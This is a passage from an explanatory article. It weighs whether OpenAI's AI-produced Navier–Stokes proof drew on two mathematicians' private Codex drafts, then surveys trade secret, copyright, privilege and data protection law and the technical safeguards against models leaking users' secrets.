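In a statement published alongside the papers and quoted at length in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster wrote that the pair had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex. On the calls, he had asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them, and was told that it did not look up user data, which addressed access but not training. "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer," he wrote. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

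OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". On training, it wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had "helped improve our models", though it thought this "unlikely".

At a press briefing the same day, Bubeck denied that OpenAI had drawn on the pair's drafts. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes him as saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." This statement is about what OpenAI typed into the model, and could be true even if the model had trained on the drafts.

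Buckmaster then wrote that the training date was an admission that OpenAI had "used training data from a period after we found our result", and asked, "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?" But OpenAI had given only the date when training began. A run that starts on 28 August can use chats from the previous spring, or no chats at all. The date shows only that the August drafts existed in time for OpenAI to include them.

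On the evening of 9 September, OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a firmer statement. It "categorically" ruled out any effect on the system, through training or otherwise, from the prompts that Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months".

### What "two months" leaves open

The denial goes back two months from 9 September, to 9 July, so it covers the drafts from the August breakthrough, the Lean proof and the rewriting, which would have helped a competitor most. It doesn't cover the first nine or ten months of the project. OpenAI's two statements are compatible, because data from those earlier months could have helped improve the model even if the recent prompts did not.

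The earlier drafts probably contained much less. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the year, while the pair worked through the literature and improved on preliminary results. A model might have learned from those drafts which method two experts thought promising and which attempts had failed, but it could hardly have learned the final proof. Knowing this much could still help a system choose among many approaches. Months of drafts on one subject also restate the same ideas in varied ways, and in the experiments with rewritten documents, models learned content best when it was restated like this.

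The denial is also narrow in that it mentions Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's prompts, Codex's replies, or any files Codex read. OpenAI may have meant to include all of these.

It also gives no reason to think influence was impossible. If OpenAI had excluded Buckmaster's account from training altogether, it could have said so for the whole year. The two-month limit may mean that chats take at least that long to reach a model, or that OpenAI had checked only the period people were asking about, but both explanations are guesses.

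Buckmaster's type of account could have affected whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the pair's prompts, because by default the company may train on data from personal accounts but not business ones. Scientific American reported that the pair had thought their prompts were private. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* found it unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as a consumer or under an enterprise agreement. He paid for his group's tools out of his own research funds, which is consistent with either.

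Some outsiders reached conclusions quickly. Joseph Perla, who runs a software company, said that AI labs read people's chats and copy their ideas every day. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had not trained on the pair's input and that the insinuation was unfair. Neither man works at OpenAI, so their confidence is weak evidence of what is in its training data.

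### How much a rumour can give away

A rumour can be valuable even if it contains no mathematics. Willison compares the dispute to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had recently argued that a rumour of a bug is enough to find a way to exploit it. People who know that a weakness exists can set agents to search for it. Similarly, an AI company that hears someone has solved a famous problem learns that the problem may be within reach.

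That matters because the search is expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model.

A one-sentence rumour could be enough to make a company set 10,000 agents to work on a proof. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company values the proof at $100 million and an attempt costs $5 million. If the company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is $1 million, so the attempt isn't worth making. A rumour that raises its estimate to 20 per cent would increase the expected gain to $20 million, enough to justify the attempt.

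A rumour that names the right problem is even more useful. Six Millennium Prize Problems were open at the time, so a company that would otherwise have divided its agents equally among them could put six times as many on the one that was ready to be solved. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved the Euler problem.

The details of this rumour were badly wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside the company. He later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, "true". Taken literally, that would have misled OpenAI, since a "true" Navier–Stokes conjecture means that flows never blow up.

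Buckmaster suspects OpenAI knew more than this. According to Scientific American, he alleged that the company had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. If somebody had passed on just the words "smooth forcing", OpenAI's staff would have had a substantial hint about which version of the problem to attack and whose papers to read. The idea would then have leaked through conversation, not through the model's weights.

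OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the problem, which would make such a hint unlikely. The prompts could confirm this, and OpenAI says it offered to show them to the pair.

### The papers that both teams could read

Bubeck acknowledged at the briefing that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The similarity isn't strong evidence that the pair's drafts reached the model, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing on the method for years and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the two men's work, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

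Using a force was an unusual choice for a human expert, which raises the question of whether anyone would have picked this method without a hint. When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, he took it as a warning sign, because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that version of the problem. Quanta likewise describes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as oddballs in a field where most people relied on computer simulations.

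This choice is less surprising for OpenAI's system, because versions C and D of the official problem allow a smooth force and OpenAI assigned groups of agents to them. An agent told to prove C would have good reason to look up earlier work on forced blowup and would soon find these papers.

The general method is therefore weak evidence of where the proof came from. How each team kept the total force smooth would be better evidence, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed that for the Euler equations. The pair had solved this step in private by 15 August. If OpenAI's proof used the same unusual device for it, the published papers would not explain the match, although two capable teams might still have found the device independently.

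Alpöge was well placed to compare the proofs. On 8 September he wrote that OpenAI's proof so far looked "more along the lines of another euler blowup proof we had" than the work he and his collaborators had just published. This makes it less likely that the model had copied the published proof from an earlier draft. But the other proof was private too, and a close resemblance to it would be just as suspicious if it had also passed through Codex. Alpöge had only begun to read OpenAI's proof, and he didn't list any steps the two proofs shared.

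### What the Euler results add

The two teams proved different theorems about the Euler equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a smooth force, while OpenAI's agents solved the harder case without one. Bubeck said the agents had used totally different means. A model that had memorized Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof would have been more likely to produce the forced version, so the unforced result is some evidence against copying.

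OpenAI stresses that the proofs "differ significantly", which is stronger evidence against copying than against the model having learned an idea from the pair's drafts. Someone who knows a good way to make ripples grow can try it with or without a force, and a model might do the same. The final theorem could then differ from the one in the drafts even though the drafts had helped.

The Euler solution could also have influenced the later proof, because OpenAI gave it to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. If the Euler group started at the same time as the first agents, it finished with only about 38 of the 88 hours left. The agents may have adapted their own Euler result, combined it with the published method for forced blowup, and produced a proof that resembled the pair's work.

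### Could the agents have found the missing step themselves?

Buckmaster and Alpöge's own progress suggests that OpenAI's model could have solved the problem without the private drafts. They made their breakthrough mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude, which anyone could pay to use. OpenAI ran thousands of copies at once of a model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If two people with weaker tools could find a way to keep the force smooth, a much larger system might find one in days.

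Experts also thought the final result was close. After seeing the pair's papers, Tao wrote that their variant of the method had a high likelihood of extending to Navier–Stokes. He already knew how they had handled the force, so his judgement shows that the last step was short for someone who had the previous one, but not how hard that previous step was to find.

Simultaneous results are not suspicious in themselves. Within hours of the pair's release, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar announced a promising candidate for an unforced Euler singularity. They had found it with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations of motion, but had not yet proved it was a true singularity. Tao (2026) called the result "completely independent" and the timing sheer coincidence. However, this group used a different method, so the coincidence was smaller than it would be if two teams arrived at the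 same method in the same month.

Several of these explanations may be partly true. The rumour explains why OpenAI started on 1 September, the published papers explain the general method, and the computing power explains the speed. The public facts can be explained without assuming that the model was also trained on the drafts, so the case that it was is weak. But those facts would look much the same if training on some older drafts had made the model slightly more inclined to try this method.

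### Developments after September

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about the conduct of AI companies. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they criticised the companies for putting competitive speed ahead of the need to check results, credit earlier work and pass on mathematical understanding. These criticisms apply whether or not OpenAI trained on anyone's drafts, because a company can also fail to credit published work.

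Others objected to the theorem itself. Howlett reported on 21 September, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Many mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up with no outside force.

Buckmaster and Alpöge answered that question on 20 November. Tao (2026) describes their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They first computed an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved it could be corrected into an exact one. With Coiculescu, they also published a proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations. Both results relied heavily on AI and came with Lean versions.

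The November proofs make it a little easier to believe that OpenAI's model found its method independently, because they are further evidence of how quickly AI tools were making such problems solvable. But they can't show where the method came from, since they came later and the Navier–Stokes proof followed another route that experts had expected to work.

The dispute had also changed how the pair published. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as writing of the unpolished Navier–Stokes paper, "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting." They rushed for fear of losing a result, even though they had never learned whether their data had leaked.

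### Who holds the evidence

OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Its records would show Buckmaster's plan and account settings throughout the year, and whether his chats, or any text derived from them, were used to train the model. An investigator would have to check both versions of the model that the agents used and any earlier model from which OpenAI built those versions. If OpenAI has de-identified his chats, it could search for the project's distinctive mathematics instead.

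The agents' messages may be just as useful. The 2.7 million they sent while working on Navier–Stokes include the first mention of the layered method and the first successful attempt to keep the force smooth. If an agent opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and the group worked out the rest through many failed attempts, then published work and computing power would be a good explanation. If the crucial step appeared early and fully formed, there would be more reason to examine the drafts. OpenAI's prompts and internal messages would also show how much its staff had heard about the pair's method.

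The published proof can't replace these records. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the proof lists only "OPENAI" as its author. Readers therefore can't tell where the strategy came from, or which parts OpenAI's staff produced and which parts its agents produced.

Buckmaster and Alpöge have their dated drafts, any Codex history they saved, and the Euler proof that Alpöge mentioned. An independent mathematician could compare these with OpenAI's proof and look for shared oddities that the mathematics doesn't require.

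A cheaper test than retraining the model without the drafts would be to give the same problem, the same stored web pages and similar computing power to a model that could not have trained on the drafts. That model could be an older one from OpenAI or one from Google, but not one from Anthropic, because the pair had also used Claude. If it also found the proof, the drafts would not have been necessary, although they might still have helped OpenAI's model find it sooner. If it failed, that might only be because it was a weaker model.

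## What do trade secret law, copyright and professional duties say?

If a model gives the chemist's recipe to a stranger, her firm may not be able to sue anyone successfully. Trade secret law protects ideas as well as wording, but in January 2026 a US court held that a woman who had developed her ideas in ChatGPT could not claim them as trade secrets. A rival who doesn't know that a suggestion came from someone's secret is probably not liable for using it. Copyright covers the wording of the chemist's notes but not the recipe. Lawyers' professional duties apply earlier, when a lawyer decides whether to put a client's information into a chatbot.

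### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets much the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

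A trade secret needs no registration and is protected for as long as it stays secret. The chemist's recipe could qualify even if every handbook lists the additive, because her competitors don't know how well it works at 143 degrees.

AI may weaken this protection even without a leak. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), warns that information can lose its value if AI makes it easier for competitors to replicate or reverse engineer. If any good model can work out a recipe from published chemistry, its owner will struggle to argue that rivals can't readily find it. Online maps had a similar effect, making some information that companies could once conceal "readily ascertainable", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*.

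### Does pasting a secret into a chatbot forfeit protection?

Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI without a lawyer in July 2025, alleging that it had turned "protocols and frameworks" she developed in ChatGPT into products such as ChatGPT Agent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls the ruling the first to deal directly with secrets that a user uploads to a generative AI platform.

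The court found that Trinidad had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep her frameworks secret. By developing them in ChatGPT, she had disclosed them to a company with no obligation to keep them confidential. Quoting a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, the court concluded that her "property right is extinguished".

She replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's output, but the court answered that owning information doesn't make it secret. She also argued that the terms were coercive, so she had not validly agreed to let OpenAI use her ideas. The court held that she had consented to the disclosure by accepting the terms, whether or not that consent was enforceable as a contract.

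This reasoning could apply to anyone who types a secret into a personal ChatGPT account. But the case is a weak precedent, because Trinidad alleged no precautions and even relied on having published her work online. Other courts don't have to follow a district court's decision, and this court didn't discuss whether turning off training would have made a difference.

Sharing a secret with an AI platform is less risky than posting it on the internet. Any rival can read a web page, while a chat goes to one provider, whose models are unlikely to learn much from a single mention. But according to IPWatchdog, commentators had predicted that courts would treat the two alike. The court asked what precautions Trinidad took, not whether a competitor had learned anything.

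The provider's terms can therefore decide whether information stays protected. Ropes & Gray argue that the same information may stay protected in a closed tool governed by a contract and lose protection in an unrestricted public one. The law blog Written Description (2025) notes that courts give great weight to contractual restrictions and to technical ones such as passwords. If the chemist's firm has a business account whose terms rule out training and require confidentiality, it has a good argument that it took reasonable measures. A personal account with training turned off is a harder case, because the setting limits what the provider does with the notes but doesn't oblige it to keep them confidential. The lack of such an obligation counted against Trinidad.

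It may also matter who pasted the secret. Trinidad disclosed her own information, while the chemist disclosed her employer's. The legal test concerns the owner's precautions, so a firm that bans personal chatbot accounts and gives staff a secure alternative can argue that it took reasonable precautions despite one employee's mistake. A firm that knows its chemists use personal accounts and does nothing would have a weaker case.

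### Who is liable when a stranger gets the recipe?

The chemist may have broken her contract with the firm, and the firm could discipline or sue her. For example, the employer in the Connecticut case *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom* took one of its former sales staff to court over confidential meetings that he had recorded with AI transcription software and could still open after he lost his job (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). But the chemist probably couldn't pay for the loss of a valuable recipe.

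The firm could also sue the provider for misappropriation, the US legal term for wrongfully taking or using a trade secret. This covers acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. It also covers using or disclosing a secret without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained this way. If the chemist accepted terms that allow training, the provider can argue that it had permission. The firm might reply that she had no authority to give permission, but it would then have to show that the provider had reason to know this. If the firm was a business customer and the provider trained on its chats after promising not to, the firm could sue for breach of contract and would have a much stronger trade secret claim.

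Even then, the firm would need to connect the provider's own conduct to the secret. In June 2026, the same California court dismissed xAI's claim in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc* that its rival OpenAI had taken trade secrets through former xAI employees. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or received what the employees took. The case therefore ended before anyone had to work out how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used the secrets. The chemist's firm would also have difficulty proving that the provider had used its recipe, and the provider's staff might not know whether the recipe was in the weights.

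Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* explains that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation, citing a 2010 California case, *Silvaco v. Intel*. The judges in that case said that baking a pie from a secret recipe uses the recipe, but eating the pie does not. By analogy, a company that runs a model with the coating recipe somewhere in its weights may not be using the recipe, while a rival that follows it in a factory clearly is.

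However, the rival must also know, or have reason to know, that the recipe was wrongfully obtained. The EU directive has a similar requirement. An engineer who asks how to stop a coating from blistering and gets ten suggestions has little reason to think one of them is stolen.

This could change if the firm writes to him with good evidence. Under the US act, someone who learns that they acquired a secret by accident or mistake can become liable for using it, unless they have already materially changed their position, for example by building a production line around it. So the firm has reason to act quickly, but it probably wouldn't discover the problem until the rival's coating was on sale.

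#### Independent discovery

The rival has a complete defence if it found the recipe independently. Under the US act, independent derivation and reverse engineering are not improper means, and under the EU directive, independent discovery is a lawful way to acquire a secret. A patent owner can stop other people from using an invention even if they thought of it themselves, but the owner has to publish the invention and the patent eventually expires. Trade secret protection can last indefinitely, but it applies only against people who obtain the secret wrongfully.

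An AI model makes this defence harder to assess. The rival discovered the recipe independently, using the model as a research tool, if the model suggested the additive because of published research, but not if it did so because it had trained on the chemist's notes, even if the rival honestly believes the discovery was independent. The two cases look the same from outside, and the firm has to prove misappropriation. A rival that uses AI for research would be wise to keep its chats and dated laboratory records, which could show that it asked an innocent question and tested the answers itself.

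If enough people get the recipe from the model, the recipe may become generally known in the industry. It would then stop being a trade secret, and any competitor could use it.

If somebody steals a recipe and posts it online, the thief is liable, but a developer whose crawler copied the page along with billions of others may have had no reason to know what was on it. A US appeals court said in 2024 that scraping information from the web may be "perfectly legitimate" in some cases, according to a trade secrets lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government.

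### Why copyright doesn't cover the recipe

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and TRIPS, a trade agreement that binds the US and the EU, also excludes "mathematical concepts as such". If copyright covered methods, the first person to describe one could control its use for decades without having to show that it was new.

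Copyright protects the chemist's notes as soon as she writes them, so a model that reproduced a page of them might infringe it. Changing a few words wouldn't avoid this, because US courts ask whether two texts are substantially similar, as Lemley and Cooper point out. But a model that gave the additive and the temperature in a sentence of its own would not infringe, and her firm fears this leak most. Likewise, copyright covers the text of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts but not the method in them for keeping the force smooth.

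Suing can also be difficult. Trinidad's copyright claim failed because she had not registered her work. US law generally requires registration before an author can sue over a US work.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright holders can also argue that the weights themselves are a copy, which could make a developer liable even if nobody extracts the text. Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about this in November 2025.

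In Munich, the music rights group GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German writers. OpenAI argued that its models learn general patterns rather than store specific training data, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that memorizing them was a form of copying. The court noted that the tokens in memorized text have very high probabilities, often close to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

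OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court held that the exception didn't apply, because memorized lyrics remain in the finished model and serve no further mining purpose. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for what ChatGPT writes. The court found OpenAI liable for the copies in both the models and the outputs, SpaceDaily reported.

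The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about training for jurisdictional reasons, which Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes as a disappointment for anyone hoping for a precedent. The remaining, narrower copyright claim was that bringing the model into the UK and distributing it there was unlawful because making its weights would have infringed copyright if done there (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

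According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Getty argued that an "infringing copy" under the UK statute need not contain a copy. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. The judge rejected Getty's argument, finding that Stable Diffusion had never stored Getty's images and holding that using copies to develop a model did not make the model itself a copy.

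| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Song lyrics | Photographs |
| Did the claimant argue that the weights contained copies? | Yes | No |
| Ruling on the model | It contained copies of the lyrics | It was not an infringing copy |
| Appeal | Pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich | Due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce specific lyrics, while the claimant in London didn't argue that the model contained copies of its work. Both courts' reasoning could apply to the same model if it contained some works and not others, and the extraction experiments suggest that models generally do.

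Either ruling could still change. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the appeal had a "real prospect of success" and that no court had considered the issue before. The Munich court ruled largely for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the AI music company Suno, but *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this judgment was not final either.

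The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. In November 2026 its adviser Szpunar (2026) gave an opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's chatbot Gemini. He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He thought Gemini might still infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances by retrieving their articles and reusing them in its answers. The court does not have to follow his advice.

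#### How easy does extraction have to be?

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a middle position, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They compare two books that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B. When given 50 tokens from anywhere in the first Harry Potter novel, the model has more than a 95 per cent chance of producing the next 50 exactly. With Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, it mentions characters the prompt hadn't named but does not reproduce the text. They would say that the model contains a copy of the first book but not the second.

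The difficult cases are in between, such as a model that produces a passage once in every 1,000 attempts. That is too often to be luck. For books published after a model's training, Lemley and Cooper report that the chance of matching a passage was at most about one in 10 quadrillion. But if the one correct output is in the model, it is hard to say why the 999 others are not, and if they all are, the model contains more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word also has every letter needed to write *Harry Potter*, but nobody thinks it contains the book, because the user has to supply the words.

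Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not legally a copy, even though the model has memorized it. They admit the line is blurred. Software that searches for the most likely text may find a passage every time if it is the model's most likely continuation, even if its probability is only one in 1,000. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients in this area as of July 2026. Their test would suit such companies better than one that treated all memorized text as a copy, but it would still expose them to claims over popular books.

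If courts decide that a model's weights are a copy of copyrighted text, everyone who downloads an open model makes another copy, and a court could in principle order the developer to destroy the model. The developer might still have a defence, for example that its use was fair or that nobody could realistically extract the text.

This would help the chemist only with the wording of the notes, because the recipe itself would have no copyright. Even for the wording, a single set of notes in a large training set would probably be too hard to extract to count as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test.

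### Lawyers and their clients' secrets

Lawyers have to protect a client's information whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. The lawyer must explain the risks, including how other people might use the information against the client, so a standard sentence in an engagement letter isn't enough. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms or consult someone who understands them.

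The ABA saw a risk even in a tool that only one firm uses. A lawyer might enter one client's information, and the tool might later reveal it to a colleague who shares it with another client or files it in court. If the firm fine-tunes a model on its own cases, this kind of leak is more plausible than one from a large public chatbot, because the firm's letters, memos and court filings restate the same facts in different ways, which makes the model more likely to learn them. The tool could also reveal the information by retrieving it from the firm's files.

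Clients can also lose legal protection by using chatbots themselves. In US law, attorney–client privilege keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they are made to get legal advice. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

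Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled on 10 February that prosecutors could read them, and issued a written explanation a week later. He gave three reasons why privilege did not apply:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
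- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't give formal legal advice. His lawyers had not told him to use it, so it made no difference that he later shared the results with them.

Rakoff considered the third point a closer call, because Heppner said he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. He also held that Heppner waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

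The reference to training is the weakest part of this reasoning. Rakoff cited a version of the privacy policy from February 2025, when Anthropic generally trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. The result probably didn't depend on the training point, since the policy also allowed disclosure to third parties and Claude isn't a lawyer.

Heppner also claimed protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this claim because Heppner wrote the reports on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. A week before Rakoff's written decision, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a litigant who was representing herself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the two rulings, but they can be partly reconciled because a person without a lawyer has to plan her own case. The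 foundation also notes that Rakoff left open whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

None of this requires a model to memorize anything. Prosecutors obtained Heppner's documents from his home, and he would have lost the argument even if Anthropic had never trained on them.

### Personal data in the weights

European data protection law gives people rights over information about them, including a right to have it erased in some circumstances. The law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so regulators have had to consider whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

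Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Its main point was that a model breaks text into tokens and holds only mathematical relationships between them, which are not information about any particular person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what users type and what a chatbot answers, but not over the weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that a developer had trained unlawfully, as long as the company handled inputs and outputs lawfully.

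The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators must assess each case. To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

1. The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data must be insignificant.
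2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether or not the user intends to, must also be insignificant.

The board's position fits the evidence better. A model that can complete someone's email address from its training data holds that address in some form, even if no single token identifies anyone, and the Munich court later rejected a similar argument about lyrics. But a failed attempt to extract personal data would not prove that a model is anonymous, because the result can depend on the kind of data and on what the attacker already knows. Furukawa and Oprea's attack, for example, worked much better on email addresses than on dates of birth.

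Hamburg's approach is easier to apply. Lemley and Cooper write that completely removing information from an existing model is very difficult and perhaps impossible. If the right to erasure covers the weights, a developer might have to retrain the model to comply, but it can use a filter to block a name in the model's answers.

Neither approach protects the recipe, because it isn't personal data. If the chemist had signed her notes, she might be able to make the provider erase her name, but the provider could still lawfully keep the temperature.

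## Which safeguards stop leaked wording, and which stop leaked ideas?

The safeguards that protect ideas as well as wording are mostly those that keep the secret out of the provider's training data. The chemist can leave the recipe out of her chat, use an account whose terms exclude training, or run a model on her firm's own machines. Once a provider has the data, most of its safeguards look for particular strings of text, so they protect a password or a page of notes much better than a recipe. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can change the model, also protects ideas, but the protection weakens quickly when several records contain the same idea.

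| Safeguard | Against leaked wording | Against leaked ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the secret out of the chat | Complete | Complete, unless the rest of the chat gives it away |
| Terms that exclude training, or zero retention | Complete if the provider keeps to them | The same |
| Running a model on one's own machines | Complete | Complete |
| Removing personal data and passwords | Good for details with a standard format | Very weak |
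| Removing duplicates | Good | Weak if people put the idea in different words |
| Differential privacy | Strong for a single record | Strong for a single record, weaker for an idea in many |
| Unlearning, or removal after training | Good against ordinary questions, but the text may return | Weak |
| Steering and output filters | Good against exact copies | Weak |

### What the sender can do

The chemist wants a tidy report, and its layout doesn't depend on the recipe, so she can write "additive A" and "temperature T" in her notes and fill in the real values afterwards. A model can't memorize a value it never received. This doesn't work if she needs advice about the value itself, such as why the coating cracks above 143 degrees.

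The rest of her notes may also reveal the secret. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob tells Charlie, and also asks Alice about the custody of her children. Deleting Alice's message leaves two others that reveal the divorce. Similarly, a chemist who reads that "additive A" is a zinc compound with a certain melting point may be able to identify it. Everyone who knows a secret also has to protect it, so her precautions can fail if one colleague pastes the full recipe into a personal account.

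Business terms that exclude training keep both the wording and the idea out of the weights, as long as the provider follows them. The provider may still store the notes for a while, which exposes them to its staff, hackers and courts. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider deletes the text once it has answered, so it can't train on the text later or hand it over. The firm still has to trust the provider during processing, and it should check the contract for exceptions, such as chats flagged for safety review. The agreement also doesn't cover copies in the firm's own logs or in connected services.

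The firm can avoid relying on a provider by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and running it on its own computers. The notes then stay inside the firm unless someone breaks in or the model has tools that send text elsewhere. But if the firm fine-tunes the model on its notes, the recipe may enter the new weights. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* describes local fine-tuning as promising only if the model's sole user is the person whose data it was fine-tuned on. If the firm gave its fine-tuned model to customers, they would have the weights and could examine them without any filter.

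### Cleaning the training data

Tools that remove personal details and passwords before training, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, leave the chemist's recipe in place. They can also miss a number written in an unusual way. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* gives the example of a social security number described in words, starting with "the first 2 digits are two two".

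Removing duplicates is a better defence. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, mixed 100 invented customer records into 1,000 maths examples and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on them for six passes. Each record contained an email address, phone number and account number. They then asked the model for each record with the same request used in training. With one copy of each record in the data, the model never gave a complete record. With three copies it gave 77 of the 100, and with eight it gave all of them. They had used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and left almost no memorization in an earlier study, so LoRA alone isn't a dependable safeguard.

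Developers may also repeat documents on purpose. For its model VaultGemma, Google drew more heavily on some sources than others, and a single document could appear up to seven times, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025). Removing duplicates during data collection therefore doesn't guarantee that a model sees each document only once.

Removing duplicates takes out the repetition that teaches a model wording, but it does much less to stop leaked ideas. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. As *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* points out, a model trained on their emails might have learned what they were investigating even if no two emails were alike. The chemist's report, slides and safety sheet would also survive duplicate removal, because each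 puts the recipe in different words, and varied wording best teaches a model content.

### How differential privacy limits what a model learns

In ordinary training, an unusual document can shift the weights noticeably. Training with differential privacy caps how much each example can shift the weights, then adds random noise to the combined shifts to hide whether any particular example was in the training data.

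Let D be the training data with the chemist's notes and D′ the same data without them. M(D) is the model that results from training on D, which varies because of the noise. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would answer a certain question with her recipe. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

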